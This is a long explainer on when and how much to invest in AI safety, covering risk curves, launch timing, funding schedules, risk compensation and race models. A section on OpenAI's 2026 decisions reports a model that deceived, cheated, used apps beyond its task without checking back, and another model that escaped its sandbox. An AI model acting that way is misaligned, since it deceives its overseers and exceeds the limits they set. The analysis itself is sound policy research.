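The earliest knowledge is worth the most if none of it is lost. But if half of it is lost each year, knowledge gained just before the peak in year 3 is worth about 50% more than knowledge gained two years earlier.

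The automation experiments give mixed evidence about how well methods transfer. The methods that Chen and colleagues tested on models up to 4.7 times as large kept their benefits. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it brought no significant improvement. They suspect that their simple implementation is part of the reason, but note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

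If AI does most of the later research, earlier human work also becomes a smaller part of the total. Suppose people have contributed 10,000 researcher-years and AI adds the equivalent of a million. With logarithmic returns, one more year of human research is then about a hundredth as valuable as it would be without the AI's contribution. But a year spent designing a better test that makes all the AI research 0.01% more productive adds the equivalent of 100 researcher-years.

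Early work also keeps its value if people need it before the peak. Cotton-Barratt doesn't want researchers to abandon safety work on early AGI, because the first appreciable risk comes in that period and nobody can go back to deal with it later. He also wants people to prepare politically for a high safety tax early, since there may be little time to negotiate once the tax starts to rise.

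## How much risk does waiting remove, and when should effort be spent?

Safety research takes time, so postponing a dangerous AI system gives people longer to make it safe. But other dangers continue during the delay, and people go without any benefits a safe system could provide.

### When to stop waiting

Let P be the probability that launching a superintelligent system now would cause a catastrophe, and suppose safety work lowers P at a constant rate r. Each year of waiting carries a chance m that something else destroys civilization first, and a successful launch ends that danger too. The chance of a good outcome from launching after t years is then

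exp(−mt)·(1 − P).

Waiting costs a fraction m of this chance per year and raises 1 − P by rP per year. It is worthwhile as long as rP is greater than m(1 − P), so the best moment to launch is when

P = m/(r + m).

In this invented example, P starts at 20% and m is 1% a year. The rates are continuous, so a rate of 100% divides the risk by about 2.7 each year.

| Rate of safety progress, r | Launch when P reaches | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome |
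|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 0 years | 80% |
| 10% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 100% | 1% | 3 years | 96% |

In this example, waiting more than 22 years isn't worthwhile, however good the safety work is, because by then the other dangers would have done as much damage as launching immediately at a 20% risk.

The rate r equals the elasticity of the risk curve multiplied by the growth rate of cumulative effort, E. If the elasticity is 0.5 and E grows by 20% a year, r is 10%. If a field does the same amount of work every year, however, r declines. After ten years of steady work, E is growing by 10% a year and r is 5%. With P at 20% and m at 1%, the best wait from then is about a year and a half, compared with 3.6 years if r stayed at 5%.

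The answer also depends on whose losses m measures. Suppose r is 10%. If civilization faces other extinction risks of 0.1% a year, it should launch when P falls to 1%, which takes 30 years if P starts at 20%. A government that sees a 1% annual chance of its own destruction would launch when P falls to 9%.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts ordinary deaths as a harm of waiting, which makes m much larger. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse aging. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

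Bostrom looks for the policy that gives people now alive the most expected years of life. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, which corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. He also assumes that a successful launch of superintelligence would lower everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, people now alive gain from a launch at any risk below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, more than the 40 they would otherwise have. If success would add only 20 years of life, they gain only if the risk is below 33%.

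He then lets people wait while safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year. If m₀ is mortality before a successful launch and m₁ is mortality afterward, the rule becomes

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Subtracting m₁ accounts for the ordinary years people live while they wait. The table shows the launch risk that follows from this formula and the waiting times Bostrom calculates for three initial risks.

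| Risk removed per year | Launch when P reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper gives 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model found the mistake.)

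Intermediate rates of progress lead to the longest waits. When progress is very slow, another year removes too little risk to justify the deaths during that year, and when it is very fast, a few years remove nearly all the risk. For an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives no wait at all if safety work removes less than about 2.3% of the risk a year. The longest wait, 9.6 years, occurs at about 7.6% a year.

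Bostrom's other assumptions matter most when progress is slow. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the basic model recommends no wait. Discounting future years of life at 3% raises the wait to 29 years, because the distant centuries that a launch might bring count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops back to zero. If people also value each extra year less the longer they live, it rises to 4.4 years. With progress of 10% a year, all four versions recommend waiting between 6.7 and 11.3 years, and the risk at launch in the last version is still 21%.

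People of different ages would choose different launch dates. Under the basic formula with 10% progress, someone with ten years left to live should accept a launch risk of 48%, while someone with 60 years left should accept only 13%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off, many of whom are old or ill, therefore favors an earlier launch.

### A brief pause once AGI exists

Safety progress may speed up once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. Bostrom models this as a burst of progress. In one scenario, AGI arrives in five years, and safety work removes 5% of the risk a year until then. The rate then jumps to 70% a year for about four months and 25% for the next year. It falls back to 5% for five years and then to 2%.

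If the risk today is 50%, it falls to 39% by the time AGI arrives. The best pause in the model is then 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to 20%. Work on the real system during that pause removes more risk than the five years before it. With an initial risk of 5%, the best pause is less than four months, and with 95% it is five years.

If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan in the model's 50% case would be to skip the five years of preparation, build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should reach AGI quickly and slow down before deploying it fully. The advice depends on the burst of progress, for which he gives reasons but no measurements. If a capable system can hide its faults, or if important tests take months, the burst will be smaller and there will be less reason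 to hurry.

In another version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and they test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. Testing can lengthen or shorten the pause. In the five-year scenario, it lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In a scenario where AGI is available immediately, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15% to 17%, because good results justify launching sooner. Both outcomes are improvements by the model's standard, but only if developers let the results change their decision.

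In the model, people can freely choose the launch date. Bostrom warns that a real pause could push research toward less careful developers, let unused computing power build up and then enable a sudden jump, or become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on safety work. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, shorter than the optimal pause in his model when the initial risk is 50%.

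### Whose interests count

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the user habryka objected that counting only people now alive practically determines the conclusion. By the same reasoning, he argued, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

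The reader who rebuilt the model tested how much this matters by assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to about 6%. Even this modest concern for the future adds at least four years to every wait in Bostrom's main table. His case for hurrying therefore depends on giving future generations very little weight.

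Jan Kulveit similarly objects that people alive today want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a count of life-years leaves this out. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's perspective all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view. He added that concern for children favors waiting and concern for aging parents favors hurrying. He thinks the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has not yet done.

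In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom objects that the paper never mentions consent. Unlike a patient choosing surgery, a developer who launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Haggstrom would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom told Kulveit that analyzing the tradeoffs can inform a decision, regardless of who ought to make it.

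Other commenters argue that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom models a drop in mortality before launch. If AGI is available immediately and the risk is 50%, this drop lengthens the pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, but he never estimates how likely it is. He replied that longevity research has been slow so far, and agreed that progress would justify a longer wait.

### When the prize is economic growth

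Jones, whose spending model appears above, studied a similar choice in *The AI Dilemma*. Society can run an AI that makes the economy grow at rate g but carries a hazard rate δ, and it must decide when to switch the AI off. Let v be the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g and brings a chance δ of losing everything, which costs δv. Society should therefore stop when

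v = g/δ.

Surveys put v at about 6 in the United States today, and it rises as people get richer. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, society should stop running the AI when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, the AI runs for 40 years and humanity has a 67% chance of surviving. If γ is 2, it runs for four and a half years and humanity has a 96% chance. If δ is 2% instead, society should never switch the AI on, because v is already above g/δ, which is now 5.

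Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding a six-month pause for safety work. The AI would bring 30% growth at a 1% yearly risk, and the pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of the cases he examines, the pause does slightly more harm than good because it delays the growth. It helps only if extra consumption loses value slowly as people get richer, and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.3%. When it does harm, the loss is around 0.4%.

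Jones's original rule suggests that this is because a safety improvement is worth more to people who will use the dangerous technology for longer. With 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, society runs the AI for 80 years under the rule if γ is 1, but for five years if γ is 2. A pause that cuts the yearly risk by a tenth lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.08 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

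Houlden also tried to find the best length of pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind those results. In the corrected version, some pause is worthwhile for certain parameter values. He cautions that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people also invest in safety research.

### How fast to spend a safety budget

Funders can choose when to spend on AGI safety. Money they save earns interest, and money they spend on research may come too early to be useful or too late to help. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model for finding the best spending schedule.

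The funder buys research and influence. Influence means control over how AI develops, gained through anything from personal contacts to legislation. With Cook's preferred values, the stock of research changes at the rate

dE/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03·E,

where x is yearly spending on research and E is cumulative effort, adjusted for the value it loses as AI changes. Doubling the spending in a given year increases that year's new research by only 23%. Spending $50 million in each of two years therefore produces 62% more research than spending $100 million in one, before any decay. This penalizes a funder who saves everything for the last moment.

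Research loses 3% of its value a year, so half is left after 23 years. Influence loses half its value in less than three years, as other companies overtake the ones that safety advocates know well. Doubling spending on influence buys only 15% more of it. Influence also gets more expensive as others compete for it. Cook estimates that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and will eventually buy 2% as much.

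The two stocks combine into a single measure of preparedness, and the user sets how well one can replace the other. The chance of success when AGI arrives follows the logistic curve from the threshold models, with preparedness in place of effort. The program searches for the spending schedule that maximizes the average chance of success over all possible arrival dates, discounting later successes by 2% a year.

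Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3%. The best rate for the rest of the 2020s averages about 35% if the median arrival date is 2030 and safety is hard, about 12% if the median is 2040 and safety is of medium difficulty, and 5–6.5% if the median is 2050 and safety is hard. The best schedules raise the discounted chance of success by 2–39%, in relative terms, compared with spending a constant 4% a year.

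The model also implies how risk changes with the budget. The discounted chance of success is 32% with the assumed budget of $4 billion, 9% with $400 million, and 67% with $40 billion. On average, each doubling of the budget adds about 7 percentage points between $400 million and $4 billion and about 11 between $4 billion and $40 billion, because the larger budgets reach the steep part of the logistic curve. A funder whose budget is still far below that part does better to save until they can reach it.

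An earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, recommends much slower spending. It assumes the amount of research needed is unknown and follows a log-normal distribution, the hump-shaped kind described above. Recommended spending peaks at 3% a year for a median AGI arrival date of 2050 and 5% if AGI is a decade away. Funders lose less by waiting in this model because money left over after AGI is valuable and they can turn any sum into research instantly. A draft of the model that gave leftover money no value recommended spending a much larger share each decade.

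### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer estimated the wealth of donors in the effective altruism movement at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks after they published. Without his fortune, their AI safety budget falls from $4 billion to about $2 billion, and in their model halving the budget lowers the discounted chance of success from 32% to 22%.

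The loss also undermines their assumption that unspent money would at first grow by 20% a year. They based it on the movement's growth since 2015, which was only about 6% a year without Bankman-Fried. When they tried a growth rate of 5%, the best spending rate was lower but still above what funders were spending.

They took their central forecast, a median arrival date of 2040, from the forecasting site Metaculus in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They also assumed that nearly all useful safety research comes from the funder's own spending, which they considered the model's biggest weakness. AI companies now pay for much of the research, and AI agents can do some of it for a few dollars an hour. The equation for research therefore probably gives the wrong figure for how much a dollar buys, though influence may still fade as quickly as they thought.

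The numbers were rough from the start. The program has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had "spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The 5–35% range shows how the answer changes with the arrival date and difficulty, but it accounts for little of the possible error in the other inputs.

In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimates the value of a better forecast. He compares a forecast with a median of 2027 to the Metaculus forecast, whose median was then 2039. If a funder is nearly certain of the later date, learning that the earlier one is right and adjusting the spending schedule improves the discounted chance of success by about 40%. In the reverse case, the improvement is about 20%. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in either forecast makes very little difference. Further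 research on timelines is therefore most useful to funders who are confident in a forecast that might be wrong.

### Which work belongs early

A funder who has chosen a spending rate must still decide what to buy first. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gives one main reason to postpone work and several reasons to start early. The reason to postpone is nearsightedness, his term for people seeing distant dangers less clearly. Early researchers may therefore work on the wrong problem or do something that others would have done anyway. Ord thought early research on a specific risk might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

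Training and work that changes the direction of the whole effort are better done early. So is recruitment, because recruits bring in more recruits. Ord suggests that an hour of recruitment could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to start early because each step depends on the one before, so extra people can't do the steps all at once.

These reasons weaken as the danger approaches. If a movement grows by 10% a year, recruiting one person 30 years before the danger arrives adds 17 people by that time, while recruiting one five years before adds 1.6. Ord was writing when surveyed researchers expected human-level AI in 25 to 35 years, and he expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from building the movement to specialist technical work. By his reasoning, anyone who now expects dangerous AI within a few years should favor technical work. Nobody knows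 the date, so in *Broad Timelines* Ord recommends planning for a wide range of dates. He thinks this matters even more for the community's portfolio of work than for any one person's choices.

Research and growth overlap. One early commenter on Ord's essay pointed out that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while a movement that only talks about research attracts people who like to talk. When discussion reopened on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, Mjreard argued that the community should have put more into growth over the past decade, since it still lacks the talent and power needed for big problems.

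## Does safety work still lower risk once developers respond to it?

A risk curve usually assumes that developers build the same AI systems however much safety work is done. If better safety methods lead them to release more capable systems, risk falls by less than the curve predicts and may even rise. This is an example of *risk compensation*, in which people take bigger risks because safety measures have made each risk smaller. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Philip Trammell, whose growth model appears above, applies the idea to AI in *notes on risk compensation*. For example, training on human feedback makes models more reliable, which may make companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

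### A developer who spends the whole gain

Trammell's developer chooses capability, K, to maximize the probability of survival multiplied by the benefit it gets if everyone survives. In a simple version, the probability of survival is 1 − K/E and the benefit is K^a, where a measures how fast the benefit grows with capability. The developer maximizes

(1 − K/E)·K^a.

A little more capability raises the benefit in the proportion a/K and lowers survival in the proportion 1/(E − K). At the best choice the two are equal, which gives K = aE/(1 + a). The probability of survival is then

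1 − K/E = 1/(1 + a).

The chance of survival does not depend on safety effort, E. If a is 1/2, for example, the developer sets K at a third of E, and the chance of survival is two thirds.

Suppose safety effort E doubles from 100 to 200 units. If capability K stayed at 33, the risk would fall from 33% to 17%, an elasticity of one. Instead, the developer raises K to 67 and the risk stays at 33%, so the elasticity after the response is zero. Doubling E halves the risk from each unit of capability, and the developer responds by doubling capability.

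### When the offset is partial, absent or more than complete

The simple version assigns a value of zero both to building nothing and to a catastrophe. Most people would much rather live without advanced AI than die, so Trammell adds a constant, k, for the value of a world without it. With a benefit of K + k and a survival probability of exp(−K/E), the developer's best choice is K = E − k, or zero if E is below k. The table uses an invented k of 50, and its last column assumes that the developer has no use for capability above 150.

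| Safety effort, E | Risk if K stayed at 50 | Capability the developer chooses | Risk after the response | Same, if K stops at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 39% | 50 | 39% | 39% |
| 200 | 22% | 150 | 53% | 53% |
| 400 | 12% | 350 | 58% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 950 | 61% | 14% |

At 50 units of effort, the technology is too dangerous for anyone to use, so the risk is zero. More safety work leads people to use it, which raises the risk. Trammell points out that if airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. But once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because flying recklessly would save passengers little more than a few minutes and some money on the ticket. The last column follows the same pattern.

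Safety work is therefore likely to raise the overall risk of catastrophe if the developer prefers no AI to a catastrophe and fear of catastrophe is keeping it far below the capability it would otherwise choose, because it responds by building a more capable system. If the developer is already close to that level, the added capability cancels only part of the safety gain, and once it has reached that level, the full gain remains. The full gain also remains if safety work multiplies the chance of survival by the same factor for every system. For example, if better security raises that chance from 60% to 66% for a weak system and from 40% to 44% for a strong one, the developer has no new reason to prefer the strong one.

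A developer needs time to build a more capable system after a safety advance, so for a while the added risk offsets only part of the safety benefit. Trammell thinks the offset is usually only partial, because safety efforts whose effects have been measured in other fields mostly reduce harm.

One commenter on Trammell's post doubted that AI companies were holding back at all. If they always go as fast as they can, they can't respond to safety work by speeding up, so the work lowers risk without being offset. Trammell largely agreed about the AI systems of the time, but he expected companies to hold back more as AI's potential benefits and dangers grew, and therefore to offset more of the effect of safety work by relaxing that restraint.

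Mistaken beliefs can make the developer's response worse. In the simple version with an a of 1/2, suppose researchers add 50 units of effort to an existing 100, but the developer believes they have added 100. The developer then raises K to 67, and the true risk rises from 33% to 44%.

For these reasons, Trammell favors work that mainly protects medium-capability systems, which developers would deploy anyway, over work that mainly makes the most capable systems usable. He also recommends evaluations that show developers risks they have underestimated. He leaves aside the separate effect of crowding out, where a developer does less safety work because outsiders have done more.

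Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that some safety measures do more harm than good. They assume that AI will eventually fail, that a more powerful system does more damage when it fails, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before failing. Suppose damage is proportional to power and a measure lets power grow tenfold before the failure. The measure then reduces expected damage only if it has more than a 90% chance of preventing the failure altogether, which their first assumption rules out. Someone who thinks permanent success is likely enough can accept the other two assumptions and still support the measure.

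### Races between developers

A developer with rivals also has to consider what they will do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and μ. Each team also chooses a level of precaution, s, between zero and one. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − h to the others, where h is the *enmity* between teams, and a disaster is worth nothing to anyone. (The paper writes e for h.)

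Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·h. It also adds ε to the danger in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = μ/(hn), so

risk = 1 − μ/(hn),

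or zero if μ is larger than hn. The paper derives similar formulas for better-informed teams. The table applies them with a μ of 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, h = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, h = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, h = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, h = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

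More rivals usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. With a μ of 5 and an h of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

Information about capabilities can raise the risk because teams learn when cutting corners would help them win. When all capabilities are public, the leader sets its precautions at its lead divided by h. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster. But public information doesn't always produce the highest risk. If μ and h are both 0.5, two teams face a 67% risk when all capabilities are public, compared with 78% when each team knows only its own.

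Precaution here is a choice that each team makes during the race, while E builds up over time, but the model can still show the effect of earlier safety research. If research halves how much each precaution slows a team down, the effect is the same as doubling μ. For two teams at full enmity that know only their own capability, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 67% to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formulas. Safety work still lowers risk here because capability is useful only for winning, so teams don't use easier precautions to gain capability for its own sake.

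*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The probability of disaster depends on the gap between what the state knows and what it deploys, and a state that fully masters the technology can use it without risk. Safety can therefore improve because states wait or because research makes a given version less dangerous.

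In one example with two states, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. The states' behavior depends on how risky the most powerful version is.

| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait, and would deploy the weaker version if the laggard caught up |
| About 17% to 20% | The laggard waits and the leader deploys the weaker version, but both would deploy the most powerful one if tied |
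| Below about 17% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they have |

Research that cuts this risk from 21% to 16% raises the overall chance of disaster, because both states stop holding back. Any further cut lowers the overall chance, since they have no restraint left to give up. When enmity is higher, states stop holding back at a higher level of risk, so safety research begins to help sooner. These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium, so real states could do worse.

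In this model, a large lead can be safe or dangerous. A state with no hope of winning gives up, but one that could still win and dreads losing will take risks with technology it barely understands. If that state catches up, it becomes more careful because it can then get the same performance more safely. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a close runner-up always makes the leader less careful. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results hold with three or more states, though two leaders and one laggard can sometimes be the safest arrangement.

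Race models also disagree about how information affects risk. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) notes that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. In its model, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead nearly decides the race. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The race models agree more about enmity. Reducing it never raises the risk in either *Racing to the Precipice* or *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

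### When a rule fixes the risk

Developers don't always choose the risk themselves. A regulator might forbid any release with more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. In the simple version of Trammell's model, the developer can then set K at 5 when E is 100 and at 10 when E is 200. The risk is 5% in both cases, down from the 33% the developer would have chosen. The rule causes the whole reduction, and safety work determines how capable a system the developer may release, or how soon. The value of releasing sooner depends on the dangers of waiting.

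Safety work can still lower risk if capability is limited. If capability K can't exceed 20, doubling safety effort E from 100 to 200 lowers the risk from 20% to 10%. Trammell suggests combining more safety work with such a limit.

Limiting the risk of each release doesn't limit the total risk if the number of releases can grow. If each model has an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, and better safety methods let a company release ten models a year instead of five, the yearly risk rises from about 5% to about 10%.

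Liability changes the developer's choice without fixing the risk. Let p be the probability of survival, B the developer's benefit and L the amount it must pay after a catastrophe. Its expected payoff is

p·B − (1 − p)·L = p·(B + L) − L.

The final L is the same whatever the developer does, so liability has the same effect as raising k by L. A developer with a k of zero and a survival probability of exp(−K/E) always accepts a 63% risk. A liability of 50 makes it behave like the developer in the earlier table, whose risk is 39% at 100 units of effort and 53% at 200. Liability lowers the risk at both levels, but with liability in place, more safety work raises the risk. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so the developer would have to pay in advance, for instance through insurance, or pay for smaller accidents.

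Actual standards are vaguer than a 5% limit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* prohibits deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development as a common feature of companies' policies. OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety advisers' recommendations, though a board committee oversees those decisions. A standard that depends on judgment may become stricter after an accident or looser when a rival pulls ahead.

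### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says that people had expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), written for the Associated Press, reports that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to weigh this against its unauthorized behavior. Trammell's model describes the same choice, since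 persistence made the system both more useful and more dangerous.

If OpenAI keeps accepting the same level of risk, a method that trains away deception would let it release a model as persistent as GPT-6.1 Astra without exceeding that level. Most of the gain would then be in capability. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, which is consistent with the level of risk it accepts having stayed the same, risen or fallen.

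*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company had already paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that the company's next model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that new monitoring added about 20% to compute costs. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the same time, so the standard was changing along with the models.

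These decisions show that safety concerns kept at least one leading developer from releasing everything it could build. The commenter's argument that companies have no restraint to relax is therefore weaker now than when Trammell published his post. But the decisions followed bad news about safety, so they don't show how much a company would relax its restraint after good news.

OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful. In June, the US government had asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The September announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes resignations, public warnings from former researchers and a shortage of compute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also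 discussing a voluntary pause with rivals, which would have meant that each company lost less by holding back.

One canceled release isn't enough evidence to separate these influences or to show what OpenAI would have done with better safety methods. News coverage is also lopsided, since reporters cover a company's decision to hold a model back, but when improved safeguards lead a company to release a riskier model, it looks like an ordinary product launch.

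## How much does the choice of curve change the value of extra work?

The models in the earlier sections start from different levels of risk and measure effort in different units, so their results are hard to compare. To isolate the effect of the curve, suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% today and that doubling all the safety work done so far would lower it to 18%. If today's effort is E = 1, each of the main curves can pass through both points.

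### Four curves through the same two points

| Curve | Formula | Risk at E = 10 | Risk at E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | P = 0.20 − 0.0289 ln E | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| Exponential to a 10% floor | P = 0.10 + 0.10·exp(−0.223(E − 1)) | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| Power law | P = 0.20·E^−0.152 | 14.1% | 9.9% |
| Logistic in log effort | P/(1 − P) = 0.25·E^−0.188 | 14.0% | 9.5% |

Each doubling of cumulative effort removes two percentage points of risk on the logarithmic curve and a tenth of the remaining risk on the power law. On the logistic curve, it multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 0.88. The power law and the logistic curve stay close together because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when the risk is low. On the exponential curve, each extra unit of effort removes a fifth of the risk above the floor.

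The next table gives the marginal value of effort, in percentage points per unit.

| Curve | At E = 1 | At E = 10 | At E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2.89 | 0.289 | 0.029 |
| Exponential to a 10% floor | 2.23 | 0.300 | Below 0.000000001 |
| Power law | 3.04 | 0.214 | 0.015 |
| Logistic in log effort | 3.00 | 0.225 | 0.016 |

(The values at E = 1 exceed two points because the slope describes the start of the doubling, and the rest of it achieves less.)

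At today's effort, the highest marginal value among the curves is only about a third above the lowest. At ten times today's effort, the curves still roughly agree, and the exponential, under which safety work can eventually achieve the least, gives the highest value. At a hundred times today's effort, more work is worthless under the exponential but still has value under the other three curves, with about twice as much under the logarithmic curve as under the power law.

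The floor matters as much as the type of curve. An exponential with no floor and one with a floor of 15% can also both pass through 20% and 18%. At E = 10, the curve with no floor gives a risk of 7.7%, and extra effort reduces risk by 0.82 points per unit. The curve with the 15% floor gives a risk of 15.1%, and extra effort reduces it by 0.026 points per unit, about a thirtieth as much. Two people can therefore agree on today's risk, the effect of a doubling and the exponential form, but disagree widely about the risk and the value of extra work once effort has grown tenfold.

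A threshold curve can't pass through both points, because if nothing changes until effort reaches 5, the risk at E = 2 is still 20%. If the threshold is spread out into a logistic S-curve centered on 5, the first doubling removes at most about 1.5 points, however wide the spread, which is less than the two points needed to reach 18%. Anyone who believes in this kind of threshold therefore has to reject the 18% figure. In the comparisons below, the threshold curve stays at 20% until E = 5 and then drops to 10%.

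### Small decisions and large ones

The four smooth curves have similar slopes at E = 1, so under any of them, a donor who adds 1% to today's total effort lowers the risk by 0.02 to 0.03 points. Today's risk alone isn't enough to calculate this reduction, because curves with the same risk at E = 1 can have different slopes there. The relevant slope is the one at the field's eventual total, so if the field will reach E = 100 before dangerous AI arrives, the value of even a tiny donation depends on the choice of curve.

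Large decisions depend on the choice of curve even when people agree on how much the first doubling of safety effort would reduce the risk. For example, a government that wants to bring the risk down to a chosen level needs to know what multiple of all the work so far that would take.

| Target risk | Logarithmic | Exponential | Power law | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.7 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
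| 10% | 32 | Never | 96 | 75 |
| 5% | 181 | Never | About 9,100 | About 4,000 |

Reducing the probability of catastrophe to 15% takes a similar amount of effort on every curve. But reducing it to 5% takes 50 times as much effort on the power law as on the logarithmic curve, and is impossible on the exponential.

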